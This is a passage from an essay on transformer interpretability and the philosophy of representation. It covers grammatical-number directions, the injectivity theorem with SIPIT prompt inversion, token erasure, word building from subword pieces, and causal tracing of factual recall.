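Lasri and colleagues studied this in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that predicts masked words and attends to both earlier and later positions. At every layer, linear probes left almost no uncertainty about whether nouns and visible verbs were singular or plural. This result satisfies the information condition and makes exploitability plausible. Lasri and colleagues then removed the directions from which a linear probe could recover grammatical number. They report strong evidence that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number to choose the verb form.

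BERT used separate subspaces for grammatical number (singular or plural) in nouns and in verbs. A single probe trained on both nouns and verbs also recovered number almost perfectly, so a probe can succeed without dividing up a state the way the model does.

Schiffman's experiments on six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, are a stronger test of behavior and role. In the late layers of each model, one direction in the state at the last token largely controlled subject-verb agreement. The agreement score is the probability that a plural prompt produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt does, so 0.5 is chance. Keeping only that direction left the score at 0.91 or higher in every model, and reversing it lowered the score to 0.10 or less. After "The key next to the cabinets", the reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51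 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Schiffman identified the direction using forms of "be", but steering along it during open-ended writing also caused errors with other verbs, such as "artificial intelligence have". This is the kind of robustness that Yetman asks for. The result of removing the direction is harder to interpret, because scores fell to 0.25 or lower, whereas a model that had merely lost track of grammatical number should score about 0.5. Perhaps other nouns, such as "cabinets", then had too much influence.

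Ablation can fail to reveal a state's role when another part of the model supplies the same information. Schiffman found an apparent example with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". At the final token, a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions was enough to produce the right name, and reversing it produced the wrong one, but removing it left the behavior largely intact.

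### Storage and processing as parts of one account

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) finds that BERT encodes the subject's number at the subject's position in the first layer, across several positions in the middle layers, and at the verb's position in the last. Lasri and colleagues place this transfer between layers 3 and 8, mostly by way of other tokens. The states represent the subject's number throughout, so the encoding is more than a passing stage of a calculation. But it isn't stored content in the strict sense, because the information doesn't stay in one form for later layers to read.

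If a vector represents something only through the processing that reads it, then describing it in terms of storage is compatible with describing it in terms of processing. The vector persists from the layer that writes it to the layer that reads it, and what it represents depends on how it is read.

In the running example, layer 1 leaves a 2 in the "table" coordinate, and the 2 is still there at the end. If layer 2 writes "cloth" because of that 2, the coordinate represents, at least in part, that the current word is "table". If layer 2 would write "cloth" anyway, only the unembedding uses the 2, as a score for "table" as the next token. The coordinate has the same value in both cases, but its content differs because different parts of the model use it.

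This view leads to more specific questions about a hidden state, such as which later layers use it, what they compute from it, and whether their outputs would change if it had a different value.

### Error and the choice of content

Harding requires that a state be able to misrepresent, in addition to carrying information that the model uses. She imagines BERT wrongly classifying "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if one of BERT's states can misrepresent a word. For Harding, a state is incorrect when it leads later layers to process the input as if the input had a property it lacks.

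Correlation alone can't explain how a state could be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is never mistaken. Similarly, if the nearby noun "cabinets" sometimes shifts a model's state towards plural, the state might represent "the subject or a nearby noun is plural", in which case it would still be correct.

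Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, on which both Harding and Landau and Keren draw, uses function to narrow down what a state represents. In Harding's summary, a state represents something if it carries information about it and that information helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has stabilized. Because a function can come from learning, a system needs no evolutionary history to have representations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training plays the role of selection for language models because it keeps the weights that reduce the loss.

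The loss rewards correct predictions of the next token, so Schiffman's direction could mean either "the subject is plural" or "write a plural verb". Suppose a model reads "The key next to the cabinets", its state points towards plural, and it writes "are". The state is false on the first interpretation, but on the second it is an instruction that the model has carried out, and an instruction can't be false. Schiffman showed that the direction does more than the unembedding direction for these verbs, which failed the same tests, but this doesn't settle which interpretation is right. Yetman's conditions don't settle it either, because he intends them only for states that describe the world, not for states that resemble commands.

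Yetman deliberately leaves out misrepresentation. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still works for a driver who stays on the highways, while someone who uses an accurate map backwards goes the wrong way. So he denies that correct and incorrect representation by themselves explain success and failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats Harding's third criterion as redundant for its purposes. Yetman's examples show that success doesn't require accuracy, but a map can be wrong about the side streets only if it represents them, so his argument still relies on the possibility of error.

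### Look-up tables as the alternative

Yetman argues that representations drive some of what language models do, and he accepts that memorization drives some of the rest. He opposes the view that a model works entirely like a look-up table, retrieving answers from a list of inputs paired with outputs instead of computing them. He finds this view in the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch together sequences from their training data, though he grants that the description may have been meant to describe the task and not the algorithm.

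His argument is that a table can't answer a question that isn't in it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives no answer for 13 × 12. So if a model handles inputs unlike any in its training, it isn't only looking things up. He relies on two experiments:

- Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They then retrained it with a quarter of the tree of possible games missing. On games from the full tree, 99.98% of its moves were legal.
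- Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 pairs of color codes and names from one part of the spectrum, then asked for names from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the pairs were scrambled. When they rotated the whole color space, so that every pair was new but the relations between colors stayed the same, the model scored 36%.

An exact table is implausible even without these results, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token texts, far more than the number of parameters in any model.

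A stronger defense of look-up appeals to approximate retrieval, which groups similar inputs together. Yetman describes a translator that has learned the French for "kitten" and is then given "kitty". The two words share pairs of letters, so the translator correctly answers *chaton*. Yetman replies that the groups are representations of features of the input. This reply succeeds partly by definition, because it leaves only an exact table as an alternative to representation. The defender still has a point, since a group based on shared letters represents spelling rather than young cats. On the key-value account, an MLP is a kind of approximate table whose entries might also be representations, so the two descriptions can be close.

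The two experiments are also weaker than they look, because they measure only behavior, which Yetman argues elsewhere in the paper can't settle the matter. A driver who collects her children by an unfamiliar route may have a map, have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to work in that town. Likewise, ruling out a table doesn't show that a model represents the relevant feature, because the model could rely on a shortcut that is neither. The color model was also wrong most of the time.

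Interventions on Othello-GPT give better evidence. Nanda and colleagues found directions for whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty", and changed a square's represented owner by adding a vector to the residual stream. The model's predicted moves then fitted the altered board. If the model were only looking up moves in a table indexed by move sequences, there would be no reason to expect this, since the moves in the input hadn't changed. The result also answers Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that a probe might recover the list of moves and work out the board by itself.

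Even here, the model did not always use the board. Late in a game, its move was often determined before it had computed the board, probably because almost every empty square was legal by then. Harding would say that the state represents the board for some tasks and not for others. Yetman prefers not to tie representation to a task, because a map of Toronto explains trips between any two points in the city. The late-game result supports Harding's more cautious wording, at least for experiments.

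### Doubts about content from text statistics

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the key conditions of several leading theories of representation. On structural theories, for example, a representation must mirror the relations among the things it represents, and linear readouts from Llama 2 arrange places much as they lie on a map. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that structure alone doesn't fix content, because different things can stand in the same relations. Landau and Keren object on similar grounds to the claim that large models converge on one representation of reality. They argue that similar states in two models may show only that both learned the same useful structure.

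Wu (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Wu classes hidden states as statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, and separates these from states that are representations in a stronger sense. Such a state is directed at something, the system's operations are sensitive to what the state is about, and the system's own organization treats a mismatch as a failure. Wu doesn't object to calling hidden states representations in a weaker sense, but thinks it's unclear whether language models have the stronger kind.

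The last requirement is the hardest for a language model to meet. During training, the loss compares the predicted token with the actual one, but never the state for grammatical number with the subject. After training, normally no loss is computed. A supporter of Shea could answer that training shaped the state's function, which sets a standard of correctness even when nothing checks the state against it.

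Wu's second requirement is difficult to test with verb agreement. When Schiffman reverses the direction for number and "are" replaces "is", the later layers may be responding to what the state is about or only to its position in a statistical space, and the verb would be the same in either case. Wu suggests that a difference might appear in inference and recombination, which states with content in the strong sense typically support. If reversing the same direction also changed a model's answer about whether there is more than one key, it would be harder to regard the state as only a switch between verb forms.

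## How much of the input token survives the layers

The embedding of "ble" identifies that token and contains no information about the surrounding text. The three views differ on what should happen to this information about the token in later layers. If the residual stream is a memory, a late layer should still be able to read "ble" from it. If a hidden state is a step in a process, the information only has to last until the layers have used it. On the third view, a late state represents the token only if later computation still depends on it.

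### The injectivity theorem

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in standard language models, two different texts almost never end in the same hidden state. If they did, nobody could tell from that state which text the model had received. The result holds even though several parts of a transformer are not injective, meaning that different inputs can give the same output. For example, RMSNorm gives the same result for a vector and its double, and attention reduces many positions to one weighted average.

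Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the state after the last layer at the last token of a prompt $s$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. If the weights start at random values and training takes a finite number $T$ of gradient steps, then with probability 1

$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The proof starts from the fact that every component of such a model is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series gives its exact value. An analytic function can't be zero over a whole region unless it is zero everywhere. For example, $\theta^2 - 1$ is zero only at 1 and −1, and a $\theta$ drawn from a normal distribution has probability zero of being exactly either value. ReLU is not analytic. It is zero for every negative input, so it outputs zero half the time when its input is drawn from a normal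 distribution centered at zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues use the fact that the squared distance between two prompts' final states is an analytic function of the weights. The final states are therefore identical either for every setting of the weights or only on a set of settings with zero volume. A single setting that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, a setting where the layers add nothing is enough, because the final state is then just the last token's embedding plus a position vector. If they differ earlier, a setting where one attention head attends almost entirely to the first position where they differ can separate them.

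Randomly initialized weights then have zero probability of causing a collision, because they are drawn from a continuous distribution and the set of weights that cause collisions has no volume. Training preserves this because a gradient step is also an analytic function of the weights and can't map a region with volume onto a set without any.

The theorem has exceptions. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding vector, swapping one for the other leaves every state unchanged. (Using one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding doesn't cause this, since each token still has its own vector.) The proof doesn't cover quantization, which rounds the weights to a small number of possible values. It also doesn't cover activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, though all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use analytic ones. Finally, it assumes plain or mini-batch gradient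 descent, whereas developers usually train large models with more elaborate optimizers such as Adam.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 17 bits, so a state can distinguish all possible prompts only up to about 3,900 tokens. The model accepts much longer texts, so some pairs of long prompts must share the same rounded state. Most of these prompts would be random strings, and nobody is likely to come across such a pair by accident.

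### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted any distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either.

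These distances are absolute, and hidden states get larger with depth, so the growing distances don't show that late layers keep prompts apart better than early ones.

In a more demanding search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, and again none collided. The closest pairs they inspected were near-duplicates, such as two copies of the same code, one with extra blank lines at the end.

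In another test, they gave 10,000 different openings from Wikipedia the same ending, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was always "dog", but in Mistral 7B any two final states were at least 3.49 apart. The state at "lazy" therefore retains differences between the openings that don't change the predicted token. These differences could still be useful, because the opening may affect what comes after "dog". A belief state would retain them too.

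### SIPIT

If every prompt has its own hidden states, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which requires the model's weights and the states at every position after some layer $l$.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "ta", "no" and "ble", and the unknown prompt is "ta" + "ble". The mask ensures that the first state depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs the model on each candidate for that token and compares the resulting state with the observed one. Once it has found "ta", it keeps that token and tries each candidate for the second position. With invented distances, the search could go like this:

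| Position | Text run through the model | Distance from the observed state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "no" | 2.1 |
| 1 | "ta" | 0 |
| 2 | "ta" + "ta" | 1.4 |
| 2 | "ta" + "no" | 1.9 |
| 2 | "ta" + "ble" | 0 |

The search tries each vocabulary token at most once per position. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that is at most a million trials, compared with about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. SIPIT also uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it found the right token after trying less than 0.25% of the vocabulary on average.

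SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, including prompts made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. It also made no errors on versions of Mistral and Llama with 4-bit weights.

The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough to identify the whole prompt. SIPIT can't recover the prompt from that state alone, because it checks each token against the state at that token's own position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from a single state to future work.

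### Reading a store or repeating the process

SIPIT finds "ble" by running the model on "ble" and checking that the result matches the hidden state. It never extracts the token from the state alone. A website checks passwords in a similar way. It stores a hash, which is a string computed from the password, and compares it with the hash of what the user enters at each login. The hash identifies the password, but the site can't read the password from it.

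A hidden state reveals more about its input than a hash does, because SIPIT can use gradients to find the right token quickly, whereas a good hash function gives no hint when a guess is nearly right. But SIPIT still has to repeat the computation that produced the state. A later layer can't do that, because it can only apply its own matrices and nonlinear functions to the vector it receives.

Nikolaou and colleagues go further, describing hidden states as "the prompt in disguise" and arguing that a system which stores them is handling the user's text. This seems right as a point about privacy, because anyone with the weights and the states can recover the text. But it doesn't establish whether the model itself keeps the token as stored content. The theorem holds before training as well as after it, so injectivity fails the untrained-network check that researchers apply to probes and isn't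 evidence of anything the model has learned to keep.

A July 2026 study tried to get closer to direct reading. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, worked with GPT-2 Small and the states after its last layer. For each position, they put an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and used gradients to change it until the model's output state resembled the observed one. Only then did they look for real tokens near that vector, and they ran the nearest ones through the model until one matched. They used prompts of 10 tokens and counted a prompt as recovered only if all 10 were right:

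| Setting | Maximum gradient steps per token | Maximum candidates tested | Web prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

The fast setting recovered only 10% of Wikipedia prompts. With 2,000 steps but only 2,000 candidates, the search recovered about 84% of web prompts, so part of the final improvement came from testing up to a fifth of the vocabulary. The gradient search usually got near the right token, and the forward runs then identified it. SIPIT, which tests real tokens throughout the search, recovered all of the first 100 web prompts and was about 27 times faster than the baseline setting.

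Most errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the embedding matrix, where these tokens lie close together, so a small error in the adjustable vector leads to the wrong neighbor. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover. The method can also detect its own failures without the original text, because a correct token reproduces the observed state almost perfectly, while a wrong one leaves a much larger mismatch that carries over to later positions.

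### Token erasure

Linear probes give different results because they must recover the token from the vector without running the model on candidates. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe used the state at one position to predict a nearby token, from three positions back to one position ahead. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rose.

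The decline was much steeper at the last token of a name or of a word with several pieces. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, probes in the early layers quickly lost the ability to recover either "Star" or "Wars" itself. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure. They found it at the ends of 5,063 names from a set of factual prompts and about 80,000 words from Wikipedia that Llama 2 splits into pieces. They suggest that it is a side effect of detokenization, in which the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. (How models join pieces into words is the subject of the next section.)

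A probe could also fail because it had seen few names during training. Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this explanation. The first and middle tokens of the same names showed no comparable drop, and the names were about as frequent in the probes' training text as the other sequences tested.

They then tried to use erasure to find the units that a model treats as words. Their score for a sequence rises when its own tokens become harder to recover between layer 1 and layer 9, and falls when the tokens before it become harder to recover. With Llama 2, 44.9% of the repeated sequences that the method picked out in Wikipedia articles were multi-token words or names. With Llama 3 the figure was only 5%, though the other sequences included phrases such as "gold medalists". The method also missed nearly all the multi-token words in the articles. So erasure seems to be a real effect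 on average, but it isn't a reliable sign that the model treats a particular sequence as a word.

### The shift from the input token to the next token

The logit lens gives a similar result for ordinary tokens. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) used it to find the depth at which a state stops resembling the current token and starts resembling the next one. The main model studied, Gemma 2 2B, uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so the lens would tend to return the input token if no layer added anything to the state.

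In one passage about the Fourier transform, the states in layers 0 to 6 mostly decoded to the input tokens, and those in layers 21 to 26 mostly decoded to the next tokens or words close to them in meaning. At "chord", for instance, the lens gave "chord" or "chords" up to layer 10, then "itself" for several layers, and finally the next word, "into". Many middle-layer readings were fragments of computer code or other unrelated strings.

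Those layer numbers come from one example. Over 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia, Lys and colleagues checked whether the current or the next token was among the lens's top five, and the next token overtook the current one at around layer 17 of 26. They also measured how far a state $h$ had moved from the vector of the current token, $e_t$, towards that of the next, $e_{t+1}$. One way to write this is

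$$p = \frac{(h - e_t)\cdot(e_{t+1} - e_t)}{\|e_{t+1} - e_t\|^2}$$

which is 0 at the current token and 1 at the next. The same kind of transition appeared in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, at different depths.

The depth at which hidden states appear to shift from the input token to candidate next tokens depends on the lens. Lombardo and colleagues used tuned lenses instead of the logit lens and found candidate next tokens from the first layer onwards. The input token may also still be present when the logit lens doesn't recover it.

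Lys and colleagues suspected that what remains of the input token gets in the way of the prediction. To test this, they trained small GPT-2-style models in which a layer could shrink the old state before adding its own output:

$$h_l = \alpha h_{l-1} + F_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

The model learned to apply the reduction mostly at the end of the network. Accuracy rose slightly on all four test sets, for example from 32.99% to 33.52% on LAMBADA, which requires predicting a word from a long context. This is some evidence that part of the old content is unhelpful by the last layers. But the gains are small, and shrinking the state weakens everything in it, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the input token.

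### What reaches the output scores

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models that take both images and text, and found that the last state contains much more than the prediction, despite the shift towards the next token. They showed a model a picture, asked whether the picture contained a certain object, and requested a one-word answer. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden states and from the final scores, called logits.

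In one test, Qwen3-VL-8B was asked yes-or-no questions about objects other than people in photographs. A probe using the model's hidden states could tell with 94% accuracy whether the photograph also contained a person. A probe using only the two scores for "Yes" and "No" did no better than chance, but one using several hundred of the highest-scoring tokens reached 92%.

Results for drawings of simple shapes followed the same pattern. A probe had to identify the color of the object in question from eight options. It was right 85% of the time using the hidden states, 14% using the top two scores and 84% using the top 30 to 40. Probes could also recover properties that the question hadn't mentioned, though somewhat less accurately. When Fedzechkina and colleagues used only the 20 highest scores for each answer, which is the most some commercial services return, accuracy fell but often stayed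 above chance.

The model computes each score as a linear function of the normalized final state, so several hundred scores provide several hundred linear measurements of the same vector. This makes it less surprising that the scores contain this information. The result shows that the final state still contains details that don't help answer the question, in a form that can be read linearly.

These details came from an image at earlier positions, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens to the token at the current position. But it is evidence against the idea that the last layers remove everything that isn't needed to predict the next token. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model can't predict which details a later question will be about. Keeping those details could be useful, or removing them might bring no benefit in training.

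### How a token can be present but unreadable

Injectivity is compatible with erasure because it requires only that any two prompts give different vectors. A linear probe can still fail on those vectors, because it needs one direction that indicates the token in every context.

Suppose a state has two numbers, and four texts lead to these states:

| Last token | State in one text | State in another text |
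|---|---|---|
| "ble" | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| "no" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

All four states differ, so an observer with a list of them can always identify the token. But no straight line separates the two "ble" states from the two "no" states, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly. A small nonlinear network could classify all four.

The running example shows another way this can happen. The final state at "ble" is (0, 2, 3), in which the "ble" coordinate is zero but the "table" coordinate is 2. Anyone who knows that the tokenizer split "table" into "ta" + "ble" can work out the last token. A linear probe could learn to do this too, by combining the directions for "table", "noble" and every other word that ends in "ble". Those words would have to be in its training text, however, and the typical name in Feucht and colleagues' test never occurred in their probes' training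 text. The probes probably lost a direction for each piece that is the same in every word, though the whole word may still imply the piece.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states of the closest prompts were only 0.001 apart after the first layer. SIPIT can use a difference that small because it computes the exact state for each candidate, but a later layer reads many overlapping features at once, so the difference could easily be lost in the interference.

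### Results that would favor each view

All three views are compatible with injectivity, since a running sum can keep the token, a process can leave traces of its starting point, and an unused trace can still identify the prompt. But erasure and the shift to the next token count against the claim that a model keeps each input token in one fixed form through all its layers. They fit well with a weaker storage view, in which the model stores the word and discards its pieces.

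The evidence for storage would be stronger if a probe trained to read out the current token at layer 2 still worked, unchanged, near the end of the network. It would also have to work at the ends of long words, where Feucht and colleagues' probes failed even though they had trained a separate one for each layer.

The best evidence for the process view would be that states converge when differences between their earlier tokens no longer affect the predictions. A researcher could choose pairs of prompts that differ in wording but lead to the same predictions for many tokens ahead, and measure the distance between their states relative to the size of the states. If that distance shrank from layer to layer, the layers would be discarding differences that have no further use. The "lazy" prompts come close to this test, but they match only in the next token, and Nikolaou and colleagues didn't adjust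 the distances for the states' growth in size.

To test the third view, a researcher could add the old direction for "ble" back into the state after the early layers have erased it. If nothing changed, the later layers would no longer be using that direction, and on this view the erased coordinate would have stopped representing the token. If the predictions became worse, the later layers would still be sensitive to the direction, which would suggest that the erasure was a useful step rather than a side effect.

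## Whether words and facts are looked up or built

Feucht and colleagues' probes suggested that a model replaces the pieces of a word with a representation of the whole word. The model could look up that representation, meaning its weights already contain a finished vector for the word and the pieces only select it. Or it could build the representation by computing a new vector from the pieces.

Some recent models contain a literal lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a module that uses fixed hash functions to turn the last few tokens into row numbers, then fetches those rows from a table of learned vectors. The tokens "ta" and "ble" together fetch the same rows in every text. The hidden state only sets a gate, a number that scales the fetched vector before it enters the residual stream. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash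 has Engram modules in two of its layers, and in the original Engram work the gates opened for multi-token names and fixed phrases. According to *Lngram* (2026), which proposes a related module, an ordinary transformer has no lookup operation and can only approximate one over several layers of attention and MLPs.

### Canonicity and the paired words

To study how an ordinary transformer handles words, Busigin and Pinter gave Llama 2 7B the same words whole and artificially split, and compared the hidden states for the two versions at the second-to-last layer. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of the state at the last piece and the state at the whole word:

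$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h^{\text{split}}\cdot h^{\text{whole}}}{\|h^{\text{split}}\|\,\|h^{\text{whole}}\|}$$

The model treats a split word more like the whole word when the split has higher canonicity. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, its top next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, the model handles "ad" + "vanced" well, but after "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

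Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that share a piece:

| Shared piece | Successful split (canonicity) | Failed split (canonicity) | What differs at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | Only what attention brings from the first piece |
| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | The last piece's own embedding, while attention brings nearly the same signal |

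For each pair, they patched one write from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far this moved the failed run's late state towards the successful word. On this scale, 0% means no change and 100% is the level that the successful split reaches by itself.

In the pairs that share the last piece, patching the attention write in Layer 1 (the second layer) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single write. The patch raised the rate at which the model's top prediction matched the one for the successful word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful splits themselves. Patching in an attention write from an unrelated word had almost no effect. In the pairs that share the first piece, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the Layer 1 MLP write closed 53%.

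Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries a signal about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The evidence for attention's role is strong. The same patch closed 51% of the gap for split words but 6%, on the same measure, for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Most of the signal came from three attention heads, which together closed 39% of the gap.

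The evidence for the MLP's role is a little weaker, because its output for "fo" + "lder" may contain information about "lder" alone as well as about "folder". The patch would transfer both, and later layers could then do some of the combining.

### Whether smooth scaling rules out a lookup

Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the Layer 1 MLP write at the last piece by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined, with no threshold or step. They take this to rule out discrete key-value retrieval, in which a key either matches and returns its value or doesn't.

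That inference seems too strong, because a looked-up vector would give the same kind of curve. Suppose the MLP fetches the finished vector (0, 2) from a table and adds it to the embedding (1, 0), and the whole word's state is (1, 2). Scaling the fetched vector then gives these results:

| $\alpha$ | State | Cosine similarity to (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1.00 |
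| 2 | (1, 4) | 0.98 |

The similarity rises smoothly and then falls, even though the vector came from a lookup table. Scaling an MLP's output tests how later layers respond to it, not how the MLP computed it.

A better test would vary the MLP's input by mixing the attention writes for "po" and "err" in different proportions, then record what the MLP writes at "or". If its write jumped from "poor" to "error" at some proportion, that would be good evidence of a discrete lookup, while a gradual blend would count against one.

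Other results in the same paper are better evidence that the model builds the word. No single write contains the word, since canonicity is still 0.78 without the Layer 1 MLP write, and removing the previous layer's MLP write does about as much damage. The splits are also artificial, so the model would seldom have seen "ta" + "ble" in training. It would have had little chance to learn a lookup table entry for that exact pair, yet many such splits work.

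Models assemble longer words in stages. Two-piece words close 80% of the gap by Layer 2, and six-piece words do so by Layer 6. The middle pieces pass on information about the first piece. Each does this over two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the piece before it. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions of five-piece words at once, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 21%.

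### Twelve models and their position encodings

Both stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but the number of layers involved depended on how the model encodes position:

| Position encoding | Models | Layers needed to close 80% of the gap for two-piece words |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 |
| ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance | 1 | 5 |
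| A learned vector for each absolute position | 5 | 5–10 |

Layers are numbered from zero. Model size, width, tokenizer and training data did not separate the groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that with RoPE a head can pick out the previous position directly, whereas a model with absolute positions first has to compute which position that is. They haven't tested this, and the twelve models differ in other ways. Training two otherwise identical models with different position encodings would be a more direct test.

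A more serious limit is that canonicity is measured against a whole-word state, so it applies only to words that also exist as single tokens. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no such token, and these are the words a model ordinarily has to build from pieces. Splitting a word could also produce a useful state that points in a different direction from the whole word's state, which canonicity would count as a partial failure.

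### The inner lexicon

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied words that the tokenizer always splits. They took the hidden state at the last piece of each word and inserted it as a single input vector into a prompt that asked Llama 2 7B to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in up to 64% of cases. For 77% of the words, it succeeded with a state from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues infer that the model has an inner lexicon, a set of known words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, and that the remaining 23% may be missing from it.

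They also think the MLPs contain this lexicon. To test this, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" + "ing" and used a lens to find the MLP writes that decoded to the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of the layers. When they removed these writes, the share of words the lens could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP writes had little or no effect.

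This test is close to circular, because the same lens was used to choose the writes and to measure the effect of removing them. A second test avoids this problem by scoring the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. Accuracy was 88% with no writes removed, 74% with random MLP writes removed, and 41% with the writes that decoded to the country's name removed. So these writes matter to later computation, whatever process produced them.

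The two accounts use different terms, but both hold that early attention gathers information from the earlier pieces and that MLPs then produce the representation of the word. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete retrieval account and cite Kaplan and colleagues among its proponents, but Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft". They say that, unlike a key-value dictionary, it combines several vectors to form a word, and that it may hold the same word in more than one layer.

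Kaplan and colleagues disagree with Busigin and Pinter about whether the MLP weights contain the word in some form that its pieces retrieve. Kaplan and colleagues say they do, so a word can be either present or absent. Busigin and Pinter say the MLP applies one continuous transformation to whatever pieces it receives, and the result can be better or worse.

Tests with misspelled words offer some support for retrieval. When Kaplan and colleagues added a typo to a word, the state at its last piece decoded to the correct spelling about 40% of the time in the best layers. We wouldn't expect a process that only combined the given pieces to correct the spelling. But a continuous function can also give similar outputs for similar inputs, so this result doesn't settle the question.

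The accounts also seem to disagree about timing. Kaplan and colleagues find that artificially split words become readable mostly from about layer 8, while Busigin and Pinter find that most of the processing is complete by layer 2. Their methods probably explain the difference. A lens can read a word only when it is present in a form that matches its embedding, whereas a patch works as soon as the state contains enough information for later layers to complete the processing.

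### Early work on the recall of facts

The same question arises for facts. The model has to produce "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown", although the text doesn't contain the answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where this happens. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which damaged the prediction, and then restored one hidden state at a time from a clean run.

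Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, so Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers store facts about a subject and add them to the state at its last token. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

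To test the proposal, they introduced an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Like *MuEdit*, it changes an MLP's second matrix $W$ so that a key $k$ returns a new value $v$. Suppose two facts have these invented vectors:

- "Space Needle" has the key (0.6, 0.8), and its value "Seattle" is (1, 1).
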